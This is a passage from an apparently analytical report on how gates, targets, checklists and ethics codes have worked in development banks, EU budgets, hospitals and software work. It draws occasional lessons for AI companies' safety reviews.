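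The timing also suggests that targets matter. In 2019, when the bank began applying gender targets to its private-sector projects, 37% of them were in the two highest categories. That share rose to 80% in 2021 and 100% by 2023. The bank also created a gender team for its private-sector department during this period, so the targets may not explain the whole increase. But when evaluators sampled 25 private-sector projects from the "effective gender mainstreaming" category, they rated 19 of them "low".

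A hypothetical road project shows how this works under the Asian Development Bank's rules. A government borrows money to resurface 120 kilometres of rural road. The project's three outputs are the road, training for 60 employees of the roads agency, and road-safety meetings in villages. The first draft does not mention women, so it has no gender elements. The project officer then requires that at least 20% of the trainees be women. One of the three outputs now has a gender indicator, so the project is classified as having "some gender elements". The officer next requires that 40% of those at the village meetings be women. Two of the three outputs now have gender indicators, so the project can qualify as effective gender mainstreaming.

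The agency keeps both promises. It sends 12 women from its head office on the course, and they return to the same jobs. Women come to the meetings and hear a talk about crossing the road safely. Those who used to walk two hours to the clinic because there was no bus still have to walk, though the road surface is better. The project would probably pass again when it closed, because the bank's final gender rating depends mainly on output targets like these.

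Suppose the officer had instead hired village women as paid road-maintenance crews and set a target for their earnings. That could change their lives, and the evaluators named new openings for women in non-traditional work as a feature of the better projects. But only one of the project's three outputs would have a gender indicator, so the project would rank below the one that changed nothing. Specialists at the bank review the quality of indicators and might reject the weaker design, although many such designs seem to get through, given the 74% figure. The World Bank's updated tag avoids the counting problem by accepting a single high-quality indicator, so someone has to judge quality.

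An AI company could make the same mistake by rating each launch on the share of product features with a completed safety check. A team could then raise its score faster by doing ten easy checks than by doing one difficult test of the most dangerous feature.

### What happens after approval

A development bank's main business is preparing and approving loans, and a marker given at the design stage adds to the rewards for a good plan. The World Bank's evaluators found that most of the gender specialists' help went into design, often just to secure the tag. Few experts were left to help while projects were running, and the budget for gender activities was too small. Some poorly designed projects succeeded because somebody invested in expertise during implementation, while some well-designed ones lost their effect without it.

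The Asian Development Bank does not require a minimum budget for a project's gender activities. Some plans promised a gender consultant, but the people running the project hired one late, merged the post with another or dropped it. The United Nations Development Programme requires each new project to have a separate gender component with at least 15% of the total budget. This requirement protects the money but does not guarantee that it is spent well.

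According to the Center for Global Development, IFAD's evaluators found that the time and money for designing projects had fallen as compliance with gender mainstreaming rose. Experience may explain part of this, since people get faster at familiar tasks. But we would also expect this pattern if compliance had come to require little more than standard wording. A manager who watched only the compliance rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the drop in time and money for project design.

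Setting aside money for gender activities can make a difference. Governments are often reluctant to borrow for them, so the Asian Development Bank reserved part of a grant fund for this purpose. Between 2021 and 2023 the fund supported 16 such projects, 11 of them in the gender equity theme category. That share is high partly because the money was meant for projects with a gender focus. Some early projects merely added a gender activity to an existing plan, such as a domestic violence shelter in a water supply project in Dushanbe, Tajikistan. Later projects were better integrated. For example, a school project in Solomon Islands included several activities to change expectations of women and men. The bank's older gender fund has received no new money since 2017.

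### The EU budget

The European Union had a treaty duty to promote gender equality in everything it does, but far less machinery for carrying it out than the banks had. The European Court of Auditors checked whether the duty had affected the EU budget from 2014 to early 2021, examining spending programmes that made up 66% of the 2014–2020 total. It concluded that the Commission had not lived up to its commitment.

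The auditors traced much of the problem to decisions at the top. For 2016 to 2019 the Commission replaced its formal gender strategy with a staff working document, which did not bind it legally or politically. The document contained no plan for carrying out gender mainstreaming and no indicators for monitoring it. Participants in the consultations had proposed gender training for all staff and gender analysis of EU policies, but the final text included neither. The Commissioner responsible for gender equality had no instruction to lead mainstreaming across the Commission, and departments did not have to name anyone to support it.

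Staff rarely analysed how the programmes would affect women and men, and the Commission published little on the budget's overall effect. But programmes were more likely to include gender equality where EU law set out detailed requirements. The treaty duty applied equally to all the programmes, so the auditors' finding suggests that the detailed requirements achieved something the general duty did not.

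The auditors recommended that the Commission track its spending on gender equality and report the results every year. The Commission has since begun scoring its spending programmes for their contribution to gender equality. British experience suggests that totals built from such scores are a poor measure of what the money achieves. The Department for International Development also marked its spending, and Risby and Todd report that its evaluators found that the scores mainly recorded intentions and that staff applied them inconsistently. The department marked gender equality as a principal aim of general budget support for Uganda and as a significant aim of similar support for Ethiopia, but gave over 80% of general budget support no gender mark.

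### Specialists, focal points and action plans

Besides setting targets, agencies have tried central units of specialists, part-time contacts in other departments, and written plans for individual projects.

Specialist units provide knowledge that most project officers lack. The Asian Development Bank had only two gender specialists at headquarters until 2008, and by 2024 it had 51 gender positions across the organization. Its 2024 evaluators found the specialists well regarded but overstretched. Other staff relied on them to drive every part of the work, and the evaluators feared this would reinforce the idea that gender results were the specialist unit's job alone. The bank has recently moved its specialists into one central division. Early reactions were positive, but some staff worried that the specialists would lose touch with the departments that run projects.

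A gender focal point is an employee who takes on gender as a duty in addition to their main job. This is a cheap way to place someone in every office, but it has often worked badly, as Risby and Todd found. At the United Nations Development Programme, focal points were often the most junior staff and had no job description for the role. In Norway's aid agency, the network had collapsed by 2004 because it lacked status, a mandate and support. Sweden's focal points knew the subject well, but their colleagues treated mainstreaming as the focal point's responsibility and did nothing themselves. Eight years later, a second Swedish evaluation found focal points still struggling to influence anyone.

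The focal point role can work if the people in it have enough time and authority. The EBRD's synthesis recommends making gender tasks a defined part of a focal point's work programme. It also describes a stronger version of the role at the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, where regional and product leads for gender often manage other staff and coordinate the focal points in each industry.

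A gender action plan sets out what a project will do for women and, ideally, who will do it, with what money and by when. Risby and Todd cite the Asian Development Bank's experience as evidence that such plans can be effective if staff use them from design through monitoring. In an earlier evaluation at the bank, 47 of 72 completed projects with a gender rating (65%) were judged to have delivered their gender results, according to the EBRD. Projects that did well on gender also tended to do well overall. But a capable team probably does everything better, including its action plan, so the figures do not show how much the plans contributed.

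Plans often set targets for activities instead of results, and often leave unclear who is responsible for carrying them out. Australia's aid agency introduced a plan in 2001 and updated it the next year, but staff used it unevenly. In 2008 the agency made monitoring and annual reviews compulsory, which Risby and Todd regard as a promising practice.

None of these evaluations tested the arrangements against one another, so any ranking is a judgement. Targets changed the most projects and did so fastest, but many of the changes were superficial. Action plans did more to connect a promise with the work that followed, if a specialist was still available to help. Focal points without time or authority seem to have achieved the least.

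The closest equivalent of a focal point in an AI company is an engineer on a product team who also looks after safety. The experience of aid agencies suggests asking how many hours that engineer has for safety work, and whether the product manager has to respond to the engineer's findings.

### A few priorities or every project

The Center for Global Development concludes that banks should move away from "blanket gender mainstreaming", choose clear objectives and put more resources into priority operations. Some projects offer little opportunity to reduce inequality, and requiring every project to try spreads specialists thinly and encourages token measures. The Asian Development Bank's evaluators similarly suggest that a few ambitious projects might suffice if the bank used them to open the way for gender work in other sectors. Evaluators of the European Investment Bank also recommended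 concentrating on sectors with known gaps where the bank could expand its approach.

The International Finance Corporation offers some evidence for this view. It set lower targets than the World Bank for the share of projects with a gender label. In its advisory services, the share of projects scoring above 55 on the evaluators' index rose from 2% to 23%, though more than a third still scored zero at the end of the period. At the World Bank, which labelled nearly everything, that share rose from 2% to 3%. The comparison is suggestive at best, because advising a company is very different from lending to a government, and the corporation's own investments showed a pattern closer to the World Bank's, with the weakest projects increasing most.

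One argument for requiring gender work in every project is that staff who can choose may confine it to sectors where its relevance is obvious. Risby and Todd found that it had collected in education and health, and that the lessons rarely spread to other sectors. They proposed building on those sectors as one option, but admitted that for most agencies this would largely mean business as usual. An agency that concentrated there could miss large effects elsewhere. The Asian Development Bank, for example, invests heavily in infrastructure that may save women hours of fetching water or travelling. Its evaluators considered these time savings its most likely contribution to equality, although the bank often failed to measure them. In their sample, infrastructure projects did not have noticeably shallower gender work than others, so a project's sector was a poor guide to whether the work could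 succeed.

Universal coverage also raised the minimum attention paid to gender. The World Bank's evaluators credit the tag with making staff and managers aware of gender inequalities, and call the wider coverage necessary but not sufficient for progress. If the bank dropped the tag, project officers might stop considering gender at all.

The two positions conflict less if an agency distinguishes projects that meet a basic standard from those that aim to transform gender relations, as the World Bank's evaluators recommend. Every project would then get a short, compulsory check, and specialists would spend most of their time where the check or the country's needs pointed to a large opportunity. Someone would have to decide where those opportunities are and answer for the decision, which the bank's country offices do not yet have to do. The evaluators found no accountability mechanism for the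 units meant to coordinate gender work in each country, and good practice depended on committed directors.

The case for checking every release is stronger at an AI company than at a bank, because a single lapse can matter far more. But that doesn't justify testing every release in the same depth. If testers have to spend as much time on a new typeface as on a model that can write working cyberattacks, they will have too little time left for the model.

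## Audits of environmental safeguards and climate spending

The World Bank varies how closely it checks projects for environmental and social harm. A dam that will flood villages gets far more scrutiny than repairs to a school, and it cannot go ahead until specialists have cleared it. For climate change, the European Union instead promised to spend a fixed share of its budget. Auditors have followed both arrangements for years, and their reports show in detail how a review gate and a spending target work in practice.

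### How a World Bank project gets cleared

The World Bank had environmental and social policies in the 1980s but did not always enforce them. In 1992 the Morse Commission reported significant failures on the Sardar Sarovar Dam in India. In response, the bank created the Inspection Panel, which hears complaints from people affected by its projects, and in 1999 it set up a separate unit to check the quality of its safeguards. *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010), a study by the bank's Independent Evaluation Group, examined how its ten safeguard policies (six environmental, two social and two legal) worked in fiscal years 1999 to 2008.

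Suppose a government wants to borrow for a hydroelectric dam that will flood three villages. Bank staff first screen the proposal and put it in category A, for projects with a very high impact. Category B is for substantial impact, and category C for little or none. Before the bank approves the loan, the government has to assess the dam's effects and plan how to limit them, including how to resettle the villagers. Where national law differs from the bank's policies, the government has to accept the higher standard. Because the risk is high, safeguards advisers and the regional environmental and social unit have to clear the project, and they can hold it up by withholding clearance. The loan then goes to the bank's Board, which can approve or refuse it.

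The bank used a less demanding process for a road-widening scheme in category B. It left the scheme's processing and supervision to the sector unit managing the project, so the staff who wanted the road built were also responsible for its safeguards.

This gave staff a reason to prefer category B, but there is no sign in the figures that they downgraded projects on a large scale. Over the ten years, category A rose from 5% to 11% of projects and category B from 37% to 51%, while category C fell from 40% to 18%. The evaluators attributed this to greater caution and more lending for infrastructure. They complained that projects with very different risks now went through the same process in category B. They also found that several category B projects at the bank's two private-sector arms would have been in category A under the World Bank's own screening.

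The bank did not apply the same safeguard requirements to development policy loans, which support a government's reforms instead of a particular project. These loans, together with sector-wide programmes and lending through local banks, had come to make up more than half the portfolio, and the safeguards suited none of them well. The safeguards' coverage could shrink without anyone weakening them, because the bank's business moved towards types of lending that the rules had not anticipated.

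### Complaints to the Inspection Panel

The Panel has three members and reports to the Board, not to the managers whose projects it investigates. People can complain while the Board is still considering a project and for up to fifteen months after it closes, according to the Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve*. The center, which campaigns for people harmed by development projects, points out that an early complaint also helps the bank, because managers can still change the design cheaply. In the invented dam example, downstream fishing families left out of the resettlement plan could complain before the Board voted.

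Complainants would first have to raise the problem with the bank's managers and give them a chance to respond. The Panel would then decide whether the complaint was admissible and whether to recommend an investigation, which the Board has to approve. The investigators would ask whether the bank had broken its own policies and whether that had contributed to harm. If they found a breach, management would have to respond, usually with an action plan agreed with the borrowing government. The Panel cannot recommend remedies, and it can verify the plan's implementation only under certain conditions. It also cannot open an investigation without a complaint, which the Bank Information Center considers a significant gap where people are afraid to complain.

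By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, or fewer than six a year, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), by a task force that the bank's Boards commissioned, gives explanations for the low number besides the possibility that most projects do little harm. Borrowers do not have to tell local people that the Panel exists, and many people do not know that the World Bank is paying for the project. The Panel's admission rules are also more complex and restrictive than those of comparable development banks, and it receives fewer cases per project. An outside review recommended simpler rules in 2024, but the bank did not adopt them when it revised the Panel's mandate the next year.

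The task force still judged the Panel effective at investigating. It reported that managers had acted in numerous cases where the Panel found a breach, and that several cases had led the bank to improve how it manages environmental and social effects. The assessment was qualitative, and the task force's sample of recent cases contained only two Panel investigations, of a road in Bolivia and a coastal project in Togo. This evidence supports the claim that complaints can change projects, but does not establish how often they do.

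In June 2026 the Boards approved a merger of the Panel with the bank's other complaints bodies. The World Bank (2026) announced that the new body will report directly to the Boards and operate independently of management, and that the existing bodies will continue under their current rules in the meantime. Writing for the campaign group Bretton Woods Project, Dustin Schäfer objected in *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) that the Boards had approved the merger before anyone had written the new body's rules. Schäfer also argued that management and several member governments had never fully accepted the Panel.

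A more serious accusation concerns the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the bank's private-sector projects. In the Bank Information Center's *Statement on WBG Boards Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026), campaigners accused the Board of interfering with the office's work and said its head, Janine Ferretti, had resigned in response. The statement gives only one side of the dispute. But a complaints body that reports to a board is independent of management, not of the board, so it has little protection if the board dislikes a finding.

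### Good plans and weak follow-up

The 2010 evaluation found that staff did clearly better work before projects were approved than afterwards. The evaluators rated preparation and appraisal satisfactory in 85% of cases. Environmental assessments, resettlement plans and similar documents were satisfactory in more than 90% of the projects reviewed. Once projects were under way, more than a third had inadequate environmental and social supervision. Staff gave unrealistic ratings, and monitoring was poor or absent.

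Staff could not get a high-risk loan approved without the documents, so they had a strong reason to produce them. After approval, no check of similar strength remained. The Independent Evaluation Group blamed staff incentives, unpredictable funding for supervision, and the delegation of supervision to the units running the projects. Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict roughly this result once a project has been approved.

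Category A projects did better, with about four-fifths of them well supervised. These were the projects that independent specialists continued to oversee, which suggests that an accountable unit can extend the effect of a gate. But they also posed the greatest risk to the bank's reputation, so managers may have watched them closely anyway. Supervision was weaker in projects that used a general policy framework instead of a specific risk assessment. Such a project might consist of dozens of small works that nobody has chosen yet when the Board approves the loan, so most of the important decisions are made after the gate.

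Even where supervision took place, it focused more on whether the borrower was following its plan than on whether the plan worked. One-fifth of the completion reports for category A projects and half of those for category B contained no information on how the safeguards had performed. The evaluators could confirm that borrowers had limited the harm in only two-thirds of their sample. The bank often had no data on the remaining third, so some of those borrowers may also have limited the harm.

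The evaluators estimated that resettlement under new projects affected the homes or livelihoods of about 166,500 more people each year. Since resettlement takes several years, more than a million people were going through it at any given time. Approving a resettlement plan before anyone moves cannot guarantee that the new land will be fertile or that compensation will arrive on time.

However, most of the safeguard policy breaches that the Inspection Panel found came from faults in project design, such as poor assessment of the effects or too little consultation with the people affected. About a fifth came from other problems during implementation. The Panel sees only projects that somebody complained about, so its cases are weak evidence about the typical project. But they show that a file could be approved while missing something that local people knew, and the evaluators' good ratings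 for documents would not necessarily reveal the omission.

The evaluators nevertheless concluded that the safeguards had helped avoid or limit large-scale harm, and that project design had improved considerably since the mid-1990s. About three-quarters of the non-governmental organizations that answered their survey thought the bank was doing better than in the 1990s, and 10% thought it was doing worse. The safeguards cost borrowers about 3% of total project costs, and in the evaluators' simplified models the benefits exceeded the costs. The case for the gate is therefore good but rests partly on judgement, because there was no comparison group of similar projects without safeguards, and the bank did not measure the benefits, so the evaluators had to estimate them from the risks involved.

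They also identified two side effects. Borrowers complied with the bank's requirements without adopting the goals as their own, and safeguards work became separated from the bank's wider work on sustainability. The second is a mild form of siloing, in which specialists became good at preventing damage from individual projects while broader questions such as climate change and the loss of species were left to other staff.

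In 2006, the bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, tried to address weak ownership by making companies responsible for meeting a set of performance standards and reporting on their own progress. Companies and other investors seemed to accept this approach more readily than the old one. But the corporation's supervision did not improve significantly, and it was inadequate in more than a quarter of projects under both systems. The evaluators also warned that companies were largely assessing themselves, a problem that an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, addressed directly.

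### The framework in force since 2018

The World Bank replaced its safeguards with an Environmental and Social Framework, which applies to investment projects begun since October 2018. The framework has ten standards and includes subjects that the old policies omitted or covered thinly, such as working conditions, community health and discrimination. According to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementing the World Bank’s Environmental and Social Framework* (2024), a plan for an evaluation of the reform, much of the attention under the old system went to the period before a project was approved. The new framework is supposed to spread that attention over the project's whole life.

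Staff can now reclassify a project when its risks change, and they are meant to give riskier projects more money and oversight. If the contractor on the invented dam brought in 2,000 workers from another region, the bank could raise the project's risk rating and send a specialist more often. Under the old system, a supervisor would probably have compared the contractor's actions with a plan written before anyone knew about the workers.

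By 2024 the bank had changed who was responsible for the budget, started an accreditation programme, made considerable progress in building up its staff, and set up a system for tracking how well borrowers met the requirements. It had made less progress on including environmental and social outcomes among the results by which it judges a project. The Independent Evaluation Group found that monitoring and reporting, grievance handling, and the shift of resources towards oversight during projects still lagged behind its 2010 recommendations. These are largely the same weaknesses it had found before the reform, and they concern what happens after a project is approved. Release gates for AI models would have the same weakness if testing stopped at launch.

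The list shows what the bank had put in place but not whether people and habitats were better protected, which the evaluation was meant to measure. The bank had 1,546 projects under the framework by July 2024, and 593 of them had been running for more than three years. But the evaluators first had to build a database, because the bank had not kept its records in a form they could analyse. The Independent Evaluation Group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* scheduled the evaluation for fiscal year 2026, alongside a parallel one of the International Finance Corporation. The evaluation comes late, because the bank had begun to streamline the framework in June 2023, before anyone had established which parts worked.

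### How the EU counts climate spending

The EU committed itself to spending at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. To find out whether it had done so, the European Commission multiplied each item of spending by one of three fixed numbers, which it calls climate coefficients. Spending that makes a substantial contribution to climate goals counts at 100%, spending with a smaller but real contribution counts at 40%, and everything else counts at 0%, as Euronews (2024) explains. The total is

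climate spending = 100% × substantial + 40% × moderate + 0% × other

The Commission adapted this method from markers that the OECD introduced in 1998 to track aid. Like the development banks' gender markers, the OECD markers score what a project is meant to do. The OECD designed them to give a general indication rather than exact sums of money.

A hypothetical programme spends €1 billion on a railway and €1 billion on local roads. If officials count 100% of the railway's cost as climate spending, the total is €1 billion, or 50% of the budget. If they count 40%, it is €400 million, or 20%. The programme would therefore meet a 30% target under the first method and miss it under the second, with no change to the railway itself.

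Neither figure measures the programme's effect on the climate. Suppose the railway saves 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year once it opens, and the roads add 20,000 tonnes a year because people drive more. The programme then saves 10,000 tonnes a year. If building the railway released 300,000 tonnes, the railway alone would take 10 years to offset those emissions, and the whole programme would take 30. The coefficients don't reflect this because they count the roads as zero rather than negative and leave out when the savings arrive.

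The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) found that the Commission counted 100% of spending on rail projects as climate spending in its main infrastructure fund, the Connecting Europe Facility, but 40% of spending on similar projects in its regional funds. It also cites research suggesting that a new railway may take five years to several decades to offset the emissions from building it.

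### Thirteen per cent instead of twenty

In 2021 the Commission reported that it had spent €216 billion on climate action, or 20.1% of the budget, and had met its target. The auditors recalculated the main items using the Commission's own three coefficients and concluded that the total was at least €72 billion too high. They estimated that about €144 billion, or 13% of the budget, went to climate action, but described their figures as indicative because the data did not allow an exact count. The largest corrections account for about €70 billion of the difference. The third column below shows the Commission's figure minus the auditors' correction.

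| Spending | Counted by the Commission (€ billion) | Remaining after the audit (€ billion) | Correction (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm payments tied to basic environmental and other rules | 17.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Support for farming in difficult areas, such as those with natural constraints | 16.1 | 0 | 16.1 |
| Village services and local development | 11.6 | 0 | 11.6 |
| Farm schemes for the environment and climate | 15.7 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
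| Rail in the Connecting Europe Facility | 15.3 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Organic farming | 7.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Electricity in the Connecting Europe Facility | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Farm payments in the top row show how a weak assumption can add a large sum to reported climate spending. Farmers who receive them must follow certain rules, some of which protect the soil. The Commission assumed that 20% of this money made a moderate contribution to the climate and multiplied that share by 40%, so 8% of the payments counted. It based the 20% on the penalty for breaking the rules. The auditors replied that actual penalties were far lower, that many farmers only got a warning, and that small farmers faced no penalties. A contribution of 8% was also too small to call moderate.

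Village services seem even less related to the climate. In a sample of 17 such projects, the auditors found that ten were local roads and only two had a link to climate action.

The Commission also changed the coefficients retroactively. It applied the next budget period's rules to transport and energy projects from 2014 to 2020, which raised the Connecting Europe Facility's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without that change, the reported total would have been about €206 billion, or roughly 19% of the budget, and the EU would have narrowly missed its target. The auditors do not accuse the Commission of making the change to meet the target, but a target gives little assurance if the organization that has to meet it can also change how progress is measured.

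Even the corrected 13% overstates how much of the spending helped the climate. It still includes €28 billion for "greening", a scheme that paid farmers for practices that benefit the environment. The auditors accepted it because the scheme's rules mentioned climate goals, as the method requires. Yet studies found that the scheme changed practices on only 2% to 5% of farmland, largely because most farmers already followed the practices it paid for. Farm emissions in the EU had not fallen since 2010, although half of the reported climate spending went to farming.

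This record is weaker evidence about dedicated budgets than it may appear, because for much of the EU's climate total, officials counted money towards the target that farmers and regions had received for other reasons. An AI company could reach a safety spending target just as easily by relabelling the routine testing it already does.

### The recovery fund

After the pandemic, the EU set up the Recovery and Resilience Facility to pay for investment and reform in its member countries. Each country had to devote at least 37% of its allocation to climate action, according to Agence Europe's *NextGenerationEU recovery plan less green than it seems*. The fund also required that the measures it financed do no significant harm to the environment. This rule addressed one flaw of the earlier system, which counted harmful projects as zero. But countries could still support fossil fuels in exceptional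 cases.

The Commission put the countries' planned climate spending at €276 billion, or 42.5% of the fund, well above the minimum. Table.Media's *EU Court of Auditors warns* (2024) reports that the auditors thought the true amount was probably at least €34.5 billion lower. Subtracting that sum leaves about €241.5 billion, or 37% of the fund. The fund may therefore still have met the minimum, but only barely. The auditors' figure is a lower bound, and a slightly larger error would put the fund below the minimum.

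The European Court of Auditors' *Green transition* (2024) called the fund's contribution to the green transition unclear and found discrepancies between what countries had planned and what they did. A country's climate share is based on the estimated costs in its plan, so the fund could meet its target on paper before anything was built. World Bank staff similarly produced good documents before approval and then neglected supervision.

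### The case for an imperfect target

The Commission defends its method as cheap and easy to apply. When the auditors recommended a common system for monitoring the effects of climate measures, it refused because of the extra work for member countries. It kept some coefficients that the auditors considered too high, arguing that changing them halfway through a budget period would make the figures hard to compare. It also declined to measure the effect of farm spending on emissions every year, saying that such effects take longer to appear and depend on many other factors.

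Some of this is reasonable. A detailed carbon account for every village project could cost more than it was worth, and a rough measure applied consistently can reveal a trend. But the argument from stability is hard to reconcile with the Commission's decision to rescore its infrastructure projects retrospectively. A rough measure is also more useful when its errors run in both directions, and nearly all the large errors the auditors found made spending look greener than it was.

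The method worked better for the regional funds. EU law fixed their coefficients in advance for detailed categories of spending, so nobody could quietly raise them at the end of the period. A study the auditors cite found that these coefficients generally reflected what the spending contributed to the climate, although the auditors still had doubts about gas and biomass projects. Detailed legal requirements had also made a difference for gender equality in the EU budget.

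A stronger defence is that even a badly measured target can change what people fund. The auditors partly agree, writing that the targets for individual programmes in the 2021–2027 budget "push for an increased focus on climate action". Even by their figures, the EU directed about €144 billion to climate action in the earlier period. But they did not estimate how much the EU would have spent without a target, so the audit does not show how much of that spending resulted from it.

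The Connecting Europe Facility had no climate target before 2021, and by the Commission's own account only 4% of its transport funding, by value, went to projects whose main aim was sustainable and efficient transport. Its climate target for 2021 to 2027 is 60%. This could redirect a great deal of money if officials use the target when they choose between a railway and a motorway, but it will change only the annual report if they choose projects as before and apply the coefficients afterwards.

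Measures other than spending may also have had the largest effects. By 2019, the EU had cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 24% below their 1990 level, exceeding its 2020 target of 20%. The Commission has reported that countries achieved most of their energy savings through taxes and legal obligations to use energy efficiently, and less through public investment. At least for energy use, binding rules on particular decisions seem to have had more effect than setting aside a share of the budget.

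Targets are also easy to withdraw. The *Bretton Woods Observer* reports that the World Bank "retired" its goal of devoting 45% of its finance to climate after criticism from the United States. Removing a bank's environmental gate would probably meet more resistance, because the bank would have to rewrite policies that borrowers, staff and complainants rely on.

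## Experiments and statistical studies of single mechanisms

Audits of development banks and EU budgets record what happened after an organization adopted a gate or a target, but seldom what would have happened without it. Studies in hospitals, software development, US workplaces and Indian factories address that comparison more directly. None took place inside an AI company, but each examines something AI companies rely on: a checklist, a written code, an accountable unit or an outside reviewer.

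### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks, for example, that it has the right patient, that any antibiotics were given on time, and that no sponge is missing. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role.

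In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Canada and Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

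The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the drop in complications, although the researchers kept the study under a year to limit this. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, but the hospitals knew about the study either way.

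The items on the checklist may not explain the whole improvement. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after they began using the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist also made teams pause and talk, which may have helped, though chance or the researchers' attention may also account for some of the drop.

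A much larger test came from Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals from July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after the checklist was introduced at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 procedures. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance.

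The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out a halving of deaths but not a modest benefit. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths among the 106,370 procedures in the later period.

Some Canadian surgeons and researchers objected to the Ontario study's method and conclusions in a reply published by Longwoods, and feared that the study would harm patients. One of them had travelled across Canada helping hospitals adopt the checklist, and so knew the subject well but had a stake in it. The Ontario study lacked a control group, but so did the eight-hospital study that had persuaded hospitals to adopt the checklist.

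Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. About 60% of the Ontario procedures did not involve a hospital stay, and the risk was already low. At the four hospitals in rich countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate also did not fall significantly (from 0.9% to 0.6%), but the complication rate did (from 10.3% to 7.1%). Ontario's complication figures came from administrative records, and Urbach and colleagues admit that the study may have missed some changes as a result.

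### Randomised trials of the checklist

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. All five specialties eventually adopted the checklist, in random order, and those still waiting served as a comparison. Complications occurred in 19.9% of the 2,212 operations before the checklist and in 11.5% of the 2,263 operations in which staff used all three parts of it. Across all 3,083 operations after its introduction, including those where staff skipped some or all of it, the rate was 12.4%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a decrease that could have been due to chance.

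*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, criticises the trial for leaving out operations where staff did not follow the checklist. The 12.4% figure includes those operations, which largely answers the objection. The review also points out that the two sets of operations differed, which is a more serious problem. Orthopaedic operations, which had fewer complications than most others in the trial, made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% of those with full use, so the average complication rate would probably have fallen somewhat even without the checklist. But after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, patients' health and other factors, the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the checklist. They also drew lots among only five specialties, which leaves more room for chance than the thousands of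 operations might suggest.

The same reviewers describe a trial in India that assigned 700 individual patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications were less common with the checklist, but the total complication rate did not differ. The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in and could have carried habits from one group to the other.

### Recorded use and real use

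After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals always reported using the checklist in at least 98% of procedures. Lucian Leape of Harvard wrote an editorial to accompany the study, and a comment in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* casts doubt on those figures. The Norwegian hospitals also give reason for doubt. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues reanalysed three of the five specialties in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization’s Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (2019). Members of the project team had given advice in operating rooms, met the surgical teams to discuss how well they were using the checklist, and posted compliance rates on the walls, but staff still used all three parts of the checklist in only 76% of operations and none in 11%.

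Whether staff used the checklist seems to have mattered. Before the checklist, 55% of patients received antibiotics before the first cut. Afterwards, 69% did in operations where staff used the whole checklist, but only 46% did where they used none of it. The surgical infection rate fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory, and the odds of death fell only for patients in those operations.

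However, nobody assigned teams at random to use the checklist well or badly. A team rushing a critically ill patient into surgery is more likely to skip the checklist, and that patient is also more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably explains much of the Dutch pattern. The Norwegian comparison between full use and no use has the same problem.

Training may also be part of the explanation. In the eight-hospital study, each hospital had a local project leader and support from its administrators, and the researchers visited every site. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals reported an educational programme or special effort, but the province did not require formal team training, so the training could vary widely between hospitals. Urbach and colleagues note that the other studies that found large effects either combined the checklist with extensive team training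 or used a much longer checklist.

A checklist should also work better if a nurse who finds a missing item can make the surgeon wait. The surgical checklist builds a pause into the operation, and differences in nurses' authority to extend it might explain why the results differ. But none of these studies compared teams whose nurses had that authority with teams whose nurses did not.

Most plausibly, the checklist prevents complications when teams use it to check their work and talk to each other, and an order to report its use does not guarantee that they will.

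### A code of ethics for software developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes a code of ethics for members to use when making decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects what developers say they would do. The study asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

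Participants then considered 11 situations, many adapted from real dilemmas that programmers had posted online. In each, they could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure. In one, they had to decide whether to copy company code to a personal drive so that they could work at home. Among professionals, 84% of those shown the code of ethics said they would stay at the office instead, as did 84% of those not shown it. McNamara and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals.

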